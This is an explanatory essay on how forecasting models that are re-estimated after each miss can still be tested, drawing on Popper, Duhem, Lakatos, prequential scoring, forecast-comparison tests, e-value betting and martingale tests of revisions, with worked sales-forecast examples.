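# Can a forecasting model that is re-estimated after each miss still be proved wrong?

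## What a miss can refute: a forecast, a model or an updating rule

A forecasting model is a procedure that uses past observations to predict future ones. Most models contain parameters, which are numbers, such as a growth rate, that the forecaster estimates from data and re-estimates when new data arrive. Many forecasts of technology costs come from such models. So do some forecasts of when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, though others rely on expert surveys or personal judgement.

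A wrong prediction ordinarily counts against the theory behind it. But if a forecaster re-estimates her model after every wrong prediction, the model soon fits the record again, and a critic may suspect that no result could ever count against it. Whether the critic is right depends on whether he is testing a single forecast, the model as it stood on the day of the forecast, or the procedure the forecaster uses to revise the model.

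### A worked example

Suppose that an analyst records the yearly sales of a new device and finds 107, 174, 400, 919 and 1,493 units in years 1 to 5. Sales seem to grow exponentially, by a constant factor each year. She takes logarithms to base 2, so that each doubling is a step of one, and fits a straight line by least squares (the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points):

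log₂(sales) = a + b × year + error

The best value of b is 1, so fitted sales double every 12 months. They are given by 100 × 2^(year − 1), which is 3,200 for year 6.

The number 3,200 alone is a point forecast. A probability forecast attaches probabilities to the possible outcomes. If the errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, the scatter of the five points gives an 80% range of about 2,400 to 4,300 for year 6, and about a 1% chance that sales reach 7,350. The forecast origin is the day she issues the forecast, at the end of year 5, and the forecast distance is the year from then to the outcome.

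Sales in year 6 come to 7,350. The analyst adds this point to the data and refits the model, meaning she recomputes a and b but keeps the straight-line form. This produces a new version, which is the model with the parameters, data and definitions it had on a stated date. She also tries a model with one extra parameter, which lets the line curve.

| Forecast origin | Model | Doubling time | Forecast for year 7 | 80% range |
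|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 5 | Straight line | 12 months | 6,400 | 4,500 to 9,100 |
| End of year 6 | Straight line, refitted | 10.2 months | 11,100 | 5,900 to 21,200 |
| End of year 6 | Line with a bend | Shrinking | 22,300 | 10,000 to 49,700 |

The miss refutes the point forecast, since sales were not 3,200. It is also evidence against the old parameters, which the refit replaces. It does not refute the exponential form. Growth may be exponential at a faster rate than five noisy points suggested, or the logarithms of sales may curve upward, in which case no straight line will fit them. Both remain possible at the end of year 6, and their forecasts for year 7 differ by a factor of two.

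Each version of the model comes from an updating rule, the procedure that turns all the data seen so far into the next forecast. The rule covers when to refit the straight line and when to replace it with another form. One miss is very weak evidence against a rule, because any rule for forecasting a noisy quantity will sometimes miss, but a run of misses can be much stronger evidence. If the logarithms do bend upward, a least-squares line through them always passes below the next point on the curve. Noise aside, an analyst who refits the line every year will then forecast too low every year, however carefully she corrects the growth rate, because the fault is in her rule, which keeps fitting a straight line.

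Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Falsifiability*, an economic analysis of how to test a possibly ignorant expert, define a theory as a function that takes the outcomes so far and returns probabilities for the next period. Their expert announces the function before any data arrive and may not change it afterwards. By this definition, "refit the line every year" is one unchanging theory, even though the line's parameters change each year. Switching to the bent curve after year 6 would be a change of theory, unless the analyst had written down beforehand what would make her switch.

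### Popper's criterion and the trouble with probabilities

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a statement belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" qualifies, because a single black swan would refute it. The point forecast of 3,200 also qualifies, but the probability forecast does not, a problem Popper himself recognized.

A fair coin can produce any finite run of heads. The probability shrinks as the run gets longer but never reaches zero, even though anyone watching would soon stop believing that the coin was fair. Probability hypotheses therefore do not rule out any observation. Popper (1959) conceded this in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, and he called the fact that scientists use such hypotheses anyway an apparently fatal blow to his basic ideas on method. Likewise, the analyst's Version 1 gave sales of 7,350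 or more a 1% chance, which does not rule them out, and even sales of a million would not have contradicted it.

Popper's solution was that scientists treat a probability hypothesis as "practically falsified" when they decide to regard very improbable events as prohibited, an idea that Olszewski and Sandroni trace to the French mathematician Cournot in 1843. Somebody then has to choose the threshold, and every choice has a drawback. If critics reject any forecast whose outcome fell in a region to which it gave a 1% probability, a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right has a 63% chance of at least one rejection in a hundred independent forecasts. If they wait instead for an event of one in ten thousand, sales in year 6 would have had to pass about 188,000 for them to reject version 1, because five points give so little information about how large the errors can be.

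Physicists can mostly ignore this choice. A gas, for example, contains so many molecules that the predicted range for its pressure hardly moves when the threshold changes by a factor of ten or more. An analyst who gets one outcome a year can't ignore it. But another part of Popper's rule does apply to the analyst. Popper allowed improbable events, and even repeated deviations, but not deviations that are systematic and reproducible, for instance always in one direction.

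Nobody can rerun year 6, so the repetition has to come from successive forecasts. Suppose that each year the analyst states the median for next year's sales, the value that sales are as likely to exceed as to fall short of. If her medians are right, the probability of eight outcomes in a row above the median is 1 in 256. Such a run counts against the rule that produced all the versions of the model, even though no single version may look bad. Someone still has to choose how improbable a run must be before the rule is rejected, a choice that proper scoring rules, which grade probability forecasts, partly avoid. A more awkward problem is that an ignorant forecaster who picks her theories at random can sometimes make rejection unlikely, as Olszewski and Sandroni prove for Popper's strict criterion.

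### Which assumption failed

Even when everyone agrees that a forecast has failed, the failure alone does not establish why. The physicist Pierre Duhem illustrated this in *Physical Theory and Experiment* with Foucault's measurements of the speed of light. Newton's emission theory, which held that light consists of tiny projectiles, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels slower in water. Duhem accepted that this refuted Newton and his followers' system as a whole, but he denied that it refuted the idea that light consists of projectiles. The prediction also depended on assumptions about the forces that water exerts on the projectiles, and those assumptions could be wrong.

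Duhem's other case shows how a claim can be rescued after a failed prediction. Otto Wiener tried to refute Neumann's claim about the direction of vibration in polarised light. The claim implied a pattern of bright and dark bands, which did not appear. Poincaré replied that the claim could be kept by changing the assumption about which physical quantity measures the brightness of light. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must infer the location of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a watch apart and inspect each wheel.

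The analyst's forecast for year 6 also rested on several assumptions: exponential growth at a constant rate, independent normal errors, correct counts, and a meaning of "device sold" that stayed the same for six years. If the maker began to include refurbished units in year 6, the assumed growth rate may still be right. Unlike Duhem's physicist, she cannot even conclude that at least one of her assumptions was false, because an outcome with a 1% chance can occur when all of them are true.

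Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's writing does not imply, as some readers have concluded, that a defender can always save a hypothesis by adjusting something else. The example supports Joy's argument, because the story about refurbished units has consequences of its own that anyone with access to the maker's ledger can check. An excuse deserves no credit if its author refuses to check it in this way.

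### Revisions that predict and revisions that absorb

A miss can be repaired in several ways, so a critic needs some way to tell a good repair from a bad one. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, the philosopher Lakatos (1970) proposed judging a series of theories, each made from the last to deal with some anomaly, rather than any single theory. A series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some novel fact, one that was improbable or even impossible under its predecessor. It is empirically progressive if observation then confirms some of these predictions. A series that fails either test is degenerating, because its defenders explain away each failure and learn nothing new about the world.

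By this test the refitted line does rather poorly. It does forecast sales of 11,100 in year 7, and version 1 gave sales that high only about a 4% chance. But its 80% range runs from roughly half the central figure to almost double, while version 1's range for the same year ran from about 30% below the centre to 40% above. The miss increased the estimate of the errors, so the new version rules out less than the old one did and will be harder to contradict. An analyst could go on refitting like this for years, with each miss widening the range and making the next surprise more likely to fall inside it.

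The bent line makes a riskier forecast in one way, since version 1 gave sales of 22,300 or more a chance of only about 0.5%. But its range is wider still, and the refitted line gives such sales a chance of about 9%, so even if sales in year 7 matched the bent line's forecast exactly, they would not decide between the two lines. A reason for the bend would help more. If the analyst says that sales accelerate because each new owner recruits others, she commits herself to a claim about who buys the device and where, which she can check.

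Lakatos also concluded, in a claim that suits forecasting less well, that there is no falsification before a better theory emerges, meaning one that explains the old theory's successes and also predicts new facts, some of them confirmed. This is sensible advice about when to abandon a research programme. But a factory owner who built for sales of 3,200 can establish that the forecasts she relied on were badly wrong, and stop relying on them, before anyone offers her a better model.

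### Why a good fit to known data proves less

After the refit, the analyst can show a line that runs reasonably close to all six points, but how much does that fit support the model? Philosophers distinguish prediction from accommodation. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis accommodates data if its author built it to fit them, and predicts them if it fits without having been built to do so. By this definition, the refitted line accommodates year 6.

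Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the weakness of accommodation to overfitting, which means fitting a model to the accidents of a data set as well as to its real pattern. With the first five years of sales, a polynomial with five parameters passes through all five points, whereas the straight line misses four. For year 6, the polynomial gives about 1,200, a fall in sales, while the line gave 3,200 and actual sales were 7,350. The polynomial fits the five points perfectly because it also fits their noise. Successful prediction guards against this, because nobody can tune a model to noise that has not yet occurred. Hitchcock and Sober tentatively suggest that accommodation is defective only when the method fails to guard against overfitting.

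Known data can therefore still support a model. Two points were enough to fix the analyst's line, so the other three could have lain far from it. They lay close, which is some evidence for exponential growth. Data she did not use to build the model can count in full, however old they are. Astronomers knew of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity, but it seems to have played no part in constructing the theory, so Dellsén classes it as a prediction. Similarly, if the analyst finds an old record of sales in year 0 that she had never consulted, she can use it to test version 1, which implies sales of 50 units that year.

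This reply is hard to apply in practice because outsiders can seldom verify which data a modeller used, and she may have settled on a straight line because she half remembered the old figures. A dated forecast of a future outcome removes that doubt. But Dellsén points out that someone who predicts first and collects the data afterwards can manipulate the data to fit the prediction, a kind of fraud that is less of a risk when the data came before the hypothesis. Someone other than the forecaster should therefore preferably record the outcomes.

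Dellsén also describes a problem with counting only predictions as support. Suppose a hypothesis has made a string of successful predictions, and someone modifies it to fit one new result as well. If only predictions count, the improved hypothesis has no support, because its author built it to fit all the results, while the inferior original keeps its support. Every refit would therefore erase the model's support. The problem eases if we credit the record to the updating rule rather than to each version of the model. The version fitted at the end of year 6 has predicted nothing yet, but the rule has produced a forecast every year before the outcome was known, and no refit can erase its hits or misses. A refitted model therefore remains testable if the forecaster fixes each forecast before the outcome arrives and critics judge the updating rule on its whole record.

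## Scoring a sequence of refitted forecasts

To judge an updating rule on its whole record, critics need a way to add up the results of forecasts from different versions of a model. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed one in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). He called his approach "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". With it, critics can turn any statistical method into a series of one-step forecasts and judge the method by how well those forecasts did.

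### Forecast, observe, score, refit

Prequential evaluation repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. The forecaster uses all the outcomes so far to issue a probability forecast for the next one, and records it.
2. The outcome arrives.
3. Somebody scores the recorded forecast against the outcome and enters the score in a ledger.
4. The forecaster adds the outcome to the data and refits the model, which gives the version that will issue the next forecast.

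Each forecast keeps its original score, even if a later version of the model fits that year better. In the sales example, version 1 forecast 3,200 for year 6, and the actual figure was 7,350. The refitted line passes through about 4,950 in year 6, which is much closer, but only the miss from 3,200 is scored because the line was refitted after the year 6 result was known.

Dawid and Vovk's *Prequential probability* states the weak prequential principle, that any criterion for judging a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts he actually issued and the outcomes that followed. This excludes some criteria that look reasonable. For example, a model that forecasts year by year also implies, before any data arrive, a probability for an event in year 10, which is an average over the forecasts it would issue for year 10 under every possible history. Critics who saw only the issued forecasts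 cannot work out that probability, so under the principle they should not use it.

The principle also means that critics can score a forecaster without seeing his model, whether he follows a formula, changes it every month or has none at all. If he updates the model by a fixed rule, his record is evidence about that rule, and so about its future forecasts, but if he changes the model whenever he likes, the record is evidence only about him.

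*Verification of Internal Risk Measure Estimates* (Davis, 2014) uses the prequential approach to check banks' estimates of their possible losses. A bank's model gives a new probability distribution each week, and Popper's problem with probabilities applies to each one. Davis concluded that it is hopeless to ask whether the distribution was correct, and that the bank should ask whether the series of forecasts achieved its purpose. He illustrates this with a Chicago weather forecaster who issued 2,820 twelve-hour rain forecasts between 1972 and 1976. Dawid grouped them by stated probability and found that it had rained about as often in each group as the forecaster had said. The forecaster was well calibrated, though this doesn't prove that the probability given for any particular day was correct.

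Calibration is a fairly low standard. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, and one who knows nothing about the weather can pass some calibration tests by updating cleverly. A useful score should also favour forecasts that distinguish wet days from dry ones.

The time order matters because it keeps later data from helping to predict earlier data. Statisticians often test models by cross-validation, in which they leave out some of the data, fit the model to the rest, predict the omitted part, and repeat until they have predicted every part. No observation helps to predict itself, but as the tutorial abstract *Prequential Analysis* points out, two observations can each help to predict the other, which makes the results somewhat too optimistic. In the sales example, year 6 would help to "predict" year 5.

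Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared several procedures for estimating how large a model's errors would be on unseen data. Their results suggest that cross-validation works acceptably for stationary series, those whose mean, variance and autocorrelation stay constant over time. On 62 real series, many of them non-stationary, the most accurate estimates came from procedures that always tested a model on data later than the data used to fit it.

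### The log score and the cost of flexibility

The log score of a probability forecast is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, a forecaster who gave the outcome 50% scores −1, and one who gave it 25% scores −2. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 0.

The log score is proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what he believes. Suppose he believes that an event has probability p but states r. His expected score is

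p × log r + (1 − p) × log(1 − r)

The slope of this expression with respect to r is proportional to p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only when r = p. The forecaster therefore lowers his expected score if he exaggerates or is too cautious.

For a Bayesian model, the summed log score has a second meaning. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a set of weights over the possible values of the parameters, and revises the weights after each outcome. To forecast the next outcome, she averages the forecasts for all parameter values using the current weights. Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, show that this average is the best forecast by a standard measure of distance between distributions, if her weights are right. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole data set is the product of these one-step forecasts:

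P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ given y₁) × … × P(yₙ given y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The left-hand side is the model's marginal likelihood, the probability it assigned in advance to all the data. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is exactly the total log score of the successive forecasts. A Bayesian who refits after every outcome therefore gets no credit for fitting outcomes already seen.

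A small example shows how this affects a needlessly flexible model. Suppose an event either happens or does not in each of ten years. One forecaster says 50% every year. A Bayesian starts by treating all long-run frequencies between 0 and 1 as equally likely and refits each year. Her forecast is (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of times the event has happened in the n years so far. The outcomes are yes, yes, no, yes, no, no, yes, yes, no, yes.

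| Forecasts | Probability given to all ten outcomes | Total log score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% every year, chosen afterwards | 1 in 837 | −9.7 |
| 50% every year | 1 in 1,024 | −10.0 |
| Refitted every year | 1 in 2,310 | −11.2 |

A frequency of 60% fits the ten years best, and only the Bayesian's model can represent it, so anyone comparing the fits after ten years would prefer her model. But her forecasts as issued did worse than the constant 50%, mostly in the early years. After two occurrences she gave the event a 75% chance in year 3, and it did not happen. The probability she assigned to the actual outcomes was lower than the constant forecast's by a factor of 1.9 over the first five years, but only 1.2 over the last five, because by then her estimate had settled near the middle.

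Refitting helps when there is something to learn from the record. Had the event happened in nine of the ten years, her forecasts would have given the record a probability of 1 in 110, compared with 1 in 1,024 for the constant 50%. A Bayesian whose prior put most of its weight near 50% would have lost less in the table and gained less here.

The sum of the log scores exactly equals the log marginal likelihood only for a Bayesian who keeps one model and one prior throughout. A forecaster who refits by least squares, or changes the form of the model halfway, can still add up the log scores of the forecasts she issued. The total then measures her updating rule, including whatever made her change the form.

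### How much of the past each refit uses

An updating rule must also specify which data go into each refit. With an expanding window, the forecaster uses the whole record to date. With a rolling window, she uses only the most recent data, such as the last three years, and drops the oldest point as each new one arrives. A rolling window adapts faster when the process changes, but its estimates are noisier because each refit uses fewer points.

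The choice of which years to fit can matter as much as the choice of model. If the sales analyst fits her straight line to years 4 to 6 instead of all six years, the doubling time falls from 10.2 months to 8 and the forecast for year 7 rises from 11,100 to 17,300. Both procedures use "the exponential model", so saying that the exponential model forecast year 7 well or badly would be ambiguous.

Analysts can also run the whole cycle on old data. They place the forecast origin at a past date, fit the model using only the data before it, score the next outcome, then move the origin forward and repeat. This procedure, called rolling-origin evaluation, produces a series of hindcasts. It is much better than fitting and testing once, because results from a single origin may reflect something peculiar to that date, as Cerqueira and colleagues note. But it lacks the safeguard of a dated forecast,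 because the analyst may already know how the series continued.

The forecaster can also fool herself when she chooses the estimation window. Rossi and Inoue (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Window Size Choice*, warn that researchers who repeat the usual tests with different windows may in effect be searching for a favourable result. A single badly chosen window can also hide real forecasting ability. They propose evaluating the forecasts over a wide range of windows and using a test that accounts for the search.

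Good scores at one forecast distance don't guarantee good scores at another. Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, examined forecasts of extreme losses on American shares, made one to ten trading days ahead with a standard model. The forecasts were miscalibrated overall, and the miscalibration grew with the distance. A forecaster who predicts dates for events ten years away should therefore record long-distance scores separately, even though they will accumulate slowly.

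### From comparing models to comparing methods

Once two forecasters have kept ledgers for the same outcomes, one of them will have the better total. Critics then want to know whether the difference could be luck. In 1995 the economists Diebold and Mariano proposed what became the standard answer. For each outcome, take the difference d between the two forecasters' scores. With P outcomes, the test statistic is

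DM = √P × (average of d) / (estimated long-run standard deviation of d)

If the forecasters are equally good and P is large, this number approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it would exceed 1.28 by chance about 10% of the time. The "long-run" standard deviation allows for possible correlation between neighbouring differences.

The calculation assumes that the differences come from a stationary process. Frazier and Poskitt (2025), in *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection*, point out that this assumption is known to fail when forecasters estimate their models' parameters. The sales example shows one reason. If σ² is the variance of the yearly errors around the true line, uncertainty about the line's position and slope adds 1.1σ² to the expected squared error of the next forecast with five years of data, but only about 0.2σ² with twenty. The analyst's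 later forecasts are therefore more accurate on average, even if the market hasn't changed, and the average difference from a rival's scores will drift too.

Later work in the 1990s, above all by the econometrician Kenneth West, dealt with estimation error by testing whether two models would forecast equally well if each had its ideal parameters, the values that the estimates would approach if the data never ran out. This approach treated estimation error as something that vanishes in large samples. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, instead kept the error in the comparison and designed their tests for forecasters whose models may well be wrong.

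Giacomini and White (2003) explain the difference in a working version of the same paper. They test the forecasting method, which consists of the model, the procedure for estimating its parameters and the window of data. Their hypothesis is that the two methods, using today's parameter estimates, have the same expected loss tomorrow given everything known today. In this report's terms, they moved the test from the form of the model to the updating rule. A model with the right form can fail such a test if the forecaster has too little data to estimate it.

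Suppose, for example, that the logarithms of sales really do curve slightly, so that the bent line is the right model and the straight line is wrong. With five years of data, estimating the bend adds 3.5σ² to the expected squared error for year 6. The straight line avoids that added error but forecasts too low on average. It still forecasts better as long as its average shortfall is less than about 1.9σ. Given the scatter in the first five years, sales could average about a quarter above the straight line before the bent line forecast better. With twenty years of data, estimating the bend would add only about 0.34σ², and the bent line would forecast better unless the curvature were tiny. West's test will tend to favour the bent line in both cases, because the right model always forecasts best with ideal parameters.

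Ideal parameters are also uninformative when one model contains the other and the smaller one is correct. The larger model's extra parameters then have ideal values of zero, so both models give the same ideal forecasts, no matter how badly the larger one forecasts in practice.

In the same working paper, Giacomini and White applied their tests to forecasts of eight American economic series, made 1, 6 and 12 months ahead from 146 monthly series. They compared three elaborate methods for handling so many predictors. For the four price indexes, they could not distinguish any of the three from a simple formula that predicts a series from its own past. For the four measures of real activity, a Bayesian method that pulls the estimates towards a prior seemed the best. A method that selects predictors one after another did poorly for most series, and often worse than the naive benchmarks.

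The theory behind this approach requires an estimation window of bounded size, so it does not cover an analyst who refits to the entire record every year. Zhu and Timmermann (2020) make a more basic objection in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* They argue that under rolling estimation the two methods can never have exactly equal expected loss at every date. If the hypothesis of equal loss is false from the start, rejecting it gives critics little evidence about which method is better. The simulations in McCracken (2019), *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, are more encouraging. They show that the tests can be accurate and powerful, but only in large enough samples. These limits do not undermine the shift from models to methods, which later authors, including Frazier and Poskitt, have adopted.

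### Betting against a forecaster

The tests so far also require critics to decide in advance how many outcomes they will collect, but people who follow a forecaster look at the record after every outcome and complain when it looks bad. If they apply an ordinary 5% test each time and stop at the first rejection, they will eventually reject even a perfect forecaster. A test that takes the form of a bet avoids this problem.

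Suppose that a forecaster gives an event probability p, while a rival gives it q. The rival starts with a capital of 1 and bets all of it at the odds implied by the forecaster's own probability. If the event happens, her capital changes by the factor q/p. If it doesn't happen, the factor is (1 − q)/(1 − p). If p is correct, the average factor is

p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1

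The bet is fair by the forecaster's own account, so he has no reason to refuse it. The rival reinvests her capital in the next bet at whatever probability he then states. Her capital after several bets is the product of the factors, which is the e-value. Dawid and Vovk describe it as the fortune of a gambler who starts with one pound and never risks going into debt. She should not be able to get rich if the forecaster is right.

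How rich is too rich? Suppose that she decides to stop betting as soon as her capital reaches 20. Stopping doesn't make a fair series of bets unfair, so if the forecaster's probabilities are correct, her expected capital at any later date is still 1. Her capital is never negative, and in every history in which she reached the target it is at least 20. The expected value is therefore at least 20 times the probability of reaching the target:

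1 ≥ 20 × P(her capital ever reaches 20)

That probability is at most 1/20, or 5%, by Ville's inequality. The bound applies to all future outcomes together, so critics may check the capital after each one, stop whenever they like, and reject the forecaster at the 5% level if the capital has ever reached 20.

In this example, the event happens four times in a row and a rival always forecasts 50%. The table compares a forecaster who stays at 20% with one who refits after each outcome.

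| Event | Forecast without refitting | Rival's capital | Forecast with refitting | Rival's capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.5 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 20% | 6.3 | 30% | 4.2 |
| 3 | 20% | 15.6 | 40% | 5.2 |
| 4 | 20% | 39.1 | 45% | 5.8 |

The forecaster who stays at 20% falls behind his rival by a factor of 2.5 with each event. After four events the rival leads by a factor of 2.5⁴, or about 39, and critics can reject the forecaster who stayed at 20%. He used one version of his model throughout, and his rule was never to refit, so the evidence counts against both the version and the rule.

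The critics cannot reject any version of the refitting forecaster's model, because each version issued only one forecast and the largest loss was a factor of 2.5. The rival's capital against his rule for refitting is 5.8, which is some evidence that the rule adapts too slowly but not enough to reject it. This evidence remains because the ledger keeps the forecasts he actually issued. If he could score all four events with his latest version, which forecasts 45%, the rival's capital would be only about 1.5 and his early losses would almost disappear.

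The forecaster can recover, but only with better forecasts. If the event keeps happening and he raises his forecast to 60, 70, 80 and then 90%, the rival, who still says 50%, loses money on each bet. After eight events her capital is down to about 1.2.

How impressive it is to survive an e-value test depends on the rivals. The forecaster survived the first four events because his rival was timid, even though by his own figures the chance of four in a row was 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45, or about 1%. Had she said 90% each time, her capital would have reached 30 after the third event and 61 after the fourth, and critics could have rejected the rule. They may not choose the bolder rival after seeing the outcomes, because some rival can always look good in hindsight. But they can divide the stake between several rivals beforehand, since an average of fair bets is also fair. With half on each of these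 two, the combined capital after four events would be about 33, enough for a rejection.

The logarithm of the e-value is the rival's total log score minus the forecaster's. For quantities such as sales, the rival uses the ratio of the two probability densities at the actual outcome, and everything else stays the same.

### Which of two forecasters is better

Rejecting one forecaster's probabilities does not show that a rival's are good, because both may be wrong. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, built e-values that compare two forecasters directly. They test the hypothesis that one forecaster has been at least as good as the other on average up to every date. An earlier test used the stronger hypothesis that one was at least as good on every occasion. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the other forecaster was better at some point, which is usually to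 be expected. Choe and Ramdas assume almost nothing about how the outcomes or forecasts arise, but they require the scores to lie within fixed limits. The log score has no lower limit, so their main example uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not).

That example compares the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. From about the 10,000th game on, the results indicate that the betting odds were better on average. A handful of games provides almost no evidence. Choe and Ramdas list each forecaster's probability that the Washington Nationals would win each of the seven games of the 2019 World Series. A rival who bet against FiveThirtyEight and said 50% before every game would have slightly more than doubled her money, far short of multiplying it by 20.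 She would have done almost as well against the betting odds.

A refitted model's average score over the whole record includes the poor forecasts from its early years, when it had little data. The average can also hide a recent deterioration, so tests designed to detect a breakdown are needed.

Frazier and Poskitt tried to improve on the Diebold-Mariano test with a similar method called sequential scoring rule evaluation. They treat one forecasting method as the benchmark, add up the differences between its scores and those of an alternative, and take the exponential of the sum, so that evidence against the benchmark multiplies as in a bet. With scores other than the log score, this product is not automatically fair, but Frazier and Poskitt prove that it becomes fair if the differences are first multiplied by a small enough constant. The largest safe constant depends on the unknown process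 that generates the data, so in practice they average the results for constants of 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

The paper tests the method on simulated data, repeating each case 1,000 times. Each simulated series had 1,000 observations, and the first 500 were used to fit the models. The method used only the last 100 outcomes, while the Diebold-Mariano test used all of the last 500. In theory, the method falsely rejects the benchmark at most about 11% of the time. The paper gives the rejection threshold as 11.11, although its own formula yields 9. The higher threshold only makes false rejections rarer.

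One comparison tested a random walk, in which each value equals the last one plus noise, against a model in which the series tends to return to its mean. When the random walk was true, the sequential method wrongly rejected it in at most 1% of repetitions. When the alternative was true, the sequential method detected this in 95% of repetitions by squared error, against 81% for the Diebold-Mariano test, and both detected it every time by log score. In a second comparison, two models gave practically equivalent forecasts, but by log score the Diebold-Mariano test favored the alternative in 20% of repetitions in one setting, against 0.1% for the sequential method. A third comparison, between two ways of combining forecasts, gave nearly equal rates of 47% and 46%.

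These results favour the sequential method, particularly as it used a fifth as many outcomes, but they come from a few artificial cases. They also provide little evidence about refitting, because Frazier and Poskitt estimated each model only once to save computing time, although the theory allows for refitted models. Even the sequential method used 100 outcomes, which would take a century to collect at one a year.

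## What the pattern of revisions shows before the outcome is known

Scoring a forecast or settling a bet requires an outcome, and someone who forecasts the date of a single distant event may wait decades for one. In the meantime she revises her forecast, perhaps every year, and critics can test those revisions because a forecaster who uses all her information cannot predict in which direction she will next revise it.

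### Why a rational forecast has no predictable direction

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that regulators will approve a drug by 2030, and a trial will report next month. She thinks there is a 40% chance of a good result, which would raise her forecast to 60%, and a 60% chance of a bad one, which would lower it to 10%. Her average forecast after the trial is therefore 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, the same as her forecast today. If the average were 35%, she would have a reason to say 35% now.

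The general result follows from the law of iterated expectations, by which today's expectation of a better-informed expectation is simply today's expectation. Let A be the event, Hₜ everything the forecaster knows at time t, and pₜ her probability for A at that time. Then

E[pₜ₊₁ | Hₜ] = E[P(A | Hₜ₊₁) | Hₜ] = P(A | Hₜ) = pₜ

The middle step works because multiplying the probability of each possible piece of news by the probability of A given that news gives the probability that both occur. In the drug example, these products are 24% and 6%. Adding them up over all possible news gives the probability of A.

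Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. It can move a long way or rise several times in a row, but nobody who knows only what the forecaster knows can expect it to rise. The property holds for a fixed event such as "approval by 2030", but not for "approval within five years", which refers to a different event each time she says it.

The average here uses the forecaster's own probabilities. If she starts from a mistaken belief, evidence will tend to move her towards the truth, and someone who already knew the truth could predict the direction of her revisions. Predictable revisions therefore show that something is wrong, but the fault may lie in her starting assumptions rather than in how she updates.

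### Do past revisions predict later ones?

In *Forecasting Efficiency*, the economist William Nordhaus (1987) turned this property into a test. He called a forecaster weakly efficient if she makes full use of at least her own past forecasts. Her revisions should then be uncorrelated with her earlier revisions. To check this, an analyst collects successive forecasts of the same quantity, such as the oil price in a given year, and regresses each revision on the one before. The slope should be zero. A positive slope means that forecasters who have just raised a forecast tend to raise it again, so they should have raised it further the first time.

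Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found that revisions were positively correlated in 50 of his 51 tests. In a related study, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf analysed about 1,200 adjustments made between 1978 and 1982 to the forecasts of four major forecasters and to the consensus forecast. They concluded that forecasters absorb news slowly and dislike large, rapid changes.

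A good estimate can still undergo large revisions. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro studied the US government's preliminary estimates of gross national product. When the first estimate showed no change in output over a quarter, one could be only 80% confident that the final figure for annual growth would lie between −2.8% and +2.8%. But the revisions could not be forecast, so they judged the preliminary estimates efficient.

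One event usually provides too few revisions for a strong test. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, therefore pooled the revisions for several events. He also considered negative correlations, where forecasters tend to take back part of each revision.

Critics would do better to test individual forecasters than a consensus. According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), an average forecast can fail a related test, which compares forecasts with outcomes, even when every forecaster is efficient, because each knows only part of the relevant information.

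### A date that keeps receding

Technology forecasters, including many who forecast AI, often publish a median date, by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. This date can move later year after year without any fault in the forecasting, even though the pattern looks like the predictable revisions that Nordhaus found.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an invention has the same chance of arriving in every year, and that the median wait is 10 years. The chance of arrival in any given year is then 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or 6.7%. A year without arrival gives her no reason to change that figure, because she already believes the chance is constant. The median wait is therefore still 10 years, and her median date becomes one year later for each year that passes without arrival.

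| Empty years so far | Median date | Probability of arrival by year 10 | Initial probability of so many empty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 10 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | Year 11 | 46% | 93% |
| 5 | Year 15 | 29% | 71% |
| 10 | Year 20 | 0% | 50% |
| 30 | Year 40 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 43 | Year 53 | 0% | 5.1% |

The probability of arrival by year 10 also falls steadily in the table, because the table includes only histories in which the invention fails to arrive. This fall is consistent with the martingale property. At the start there is a 93.3% chance that the probability falls to 46.4% after a year, and a 6.7% chance that the invention arrives and the probability jumps to 100%. The average is exactly 50%, the same as the starting probability. Anyone who studies only inventions that have not yet arrived will miss the jumps. Critics who apply Nordhaus's test to such forecasts must therefore include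 events that did happen.

The median date can drift even when they do this. After one year, the median is year 11 with probability 93.3% and year 1 with probability 6.7%. These average 10.3, so the forecaster expects the median to move about four months later. The mean date starts at about year 14.9, and its expected value a year later is the same. This is because the law of iterated expectations applies to means but not to medians. The law also covers probabilities, since a probability is the mean of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

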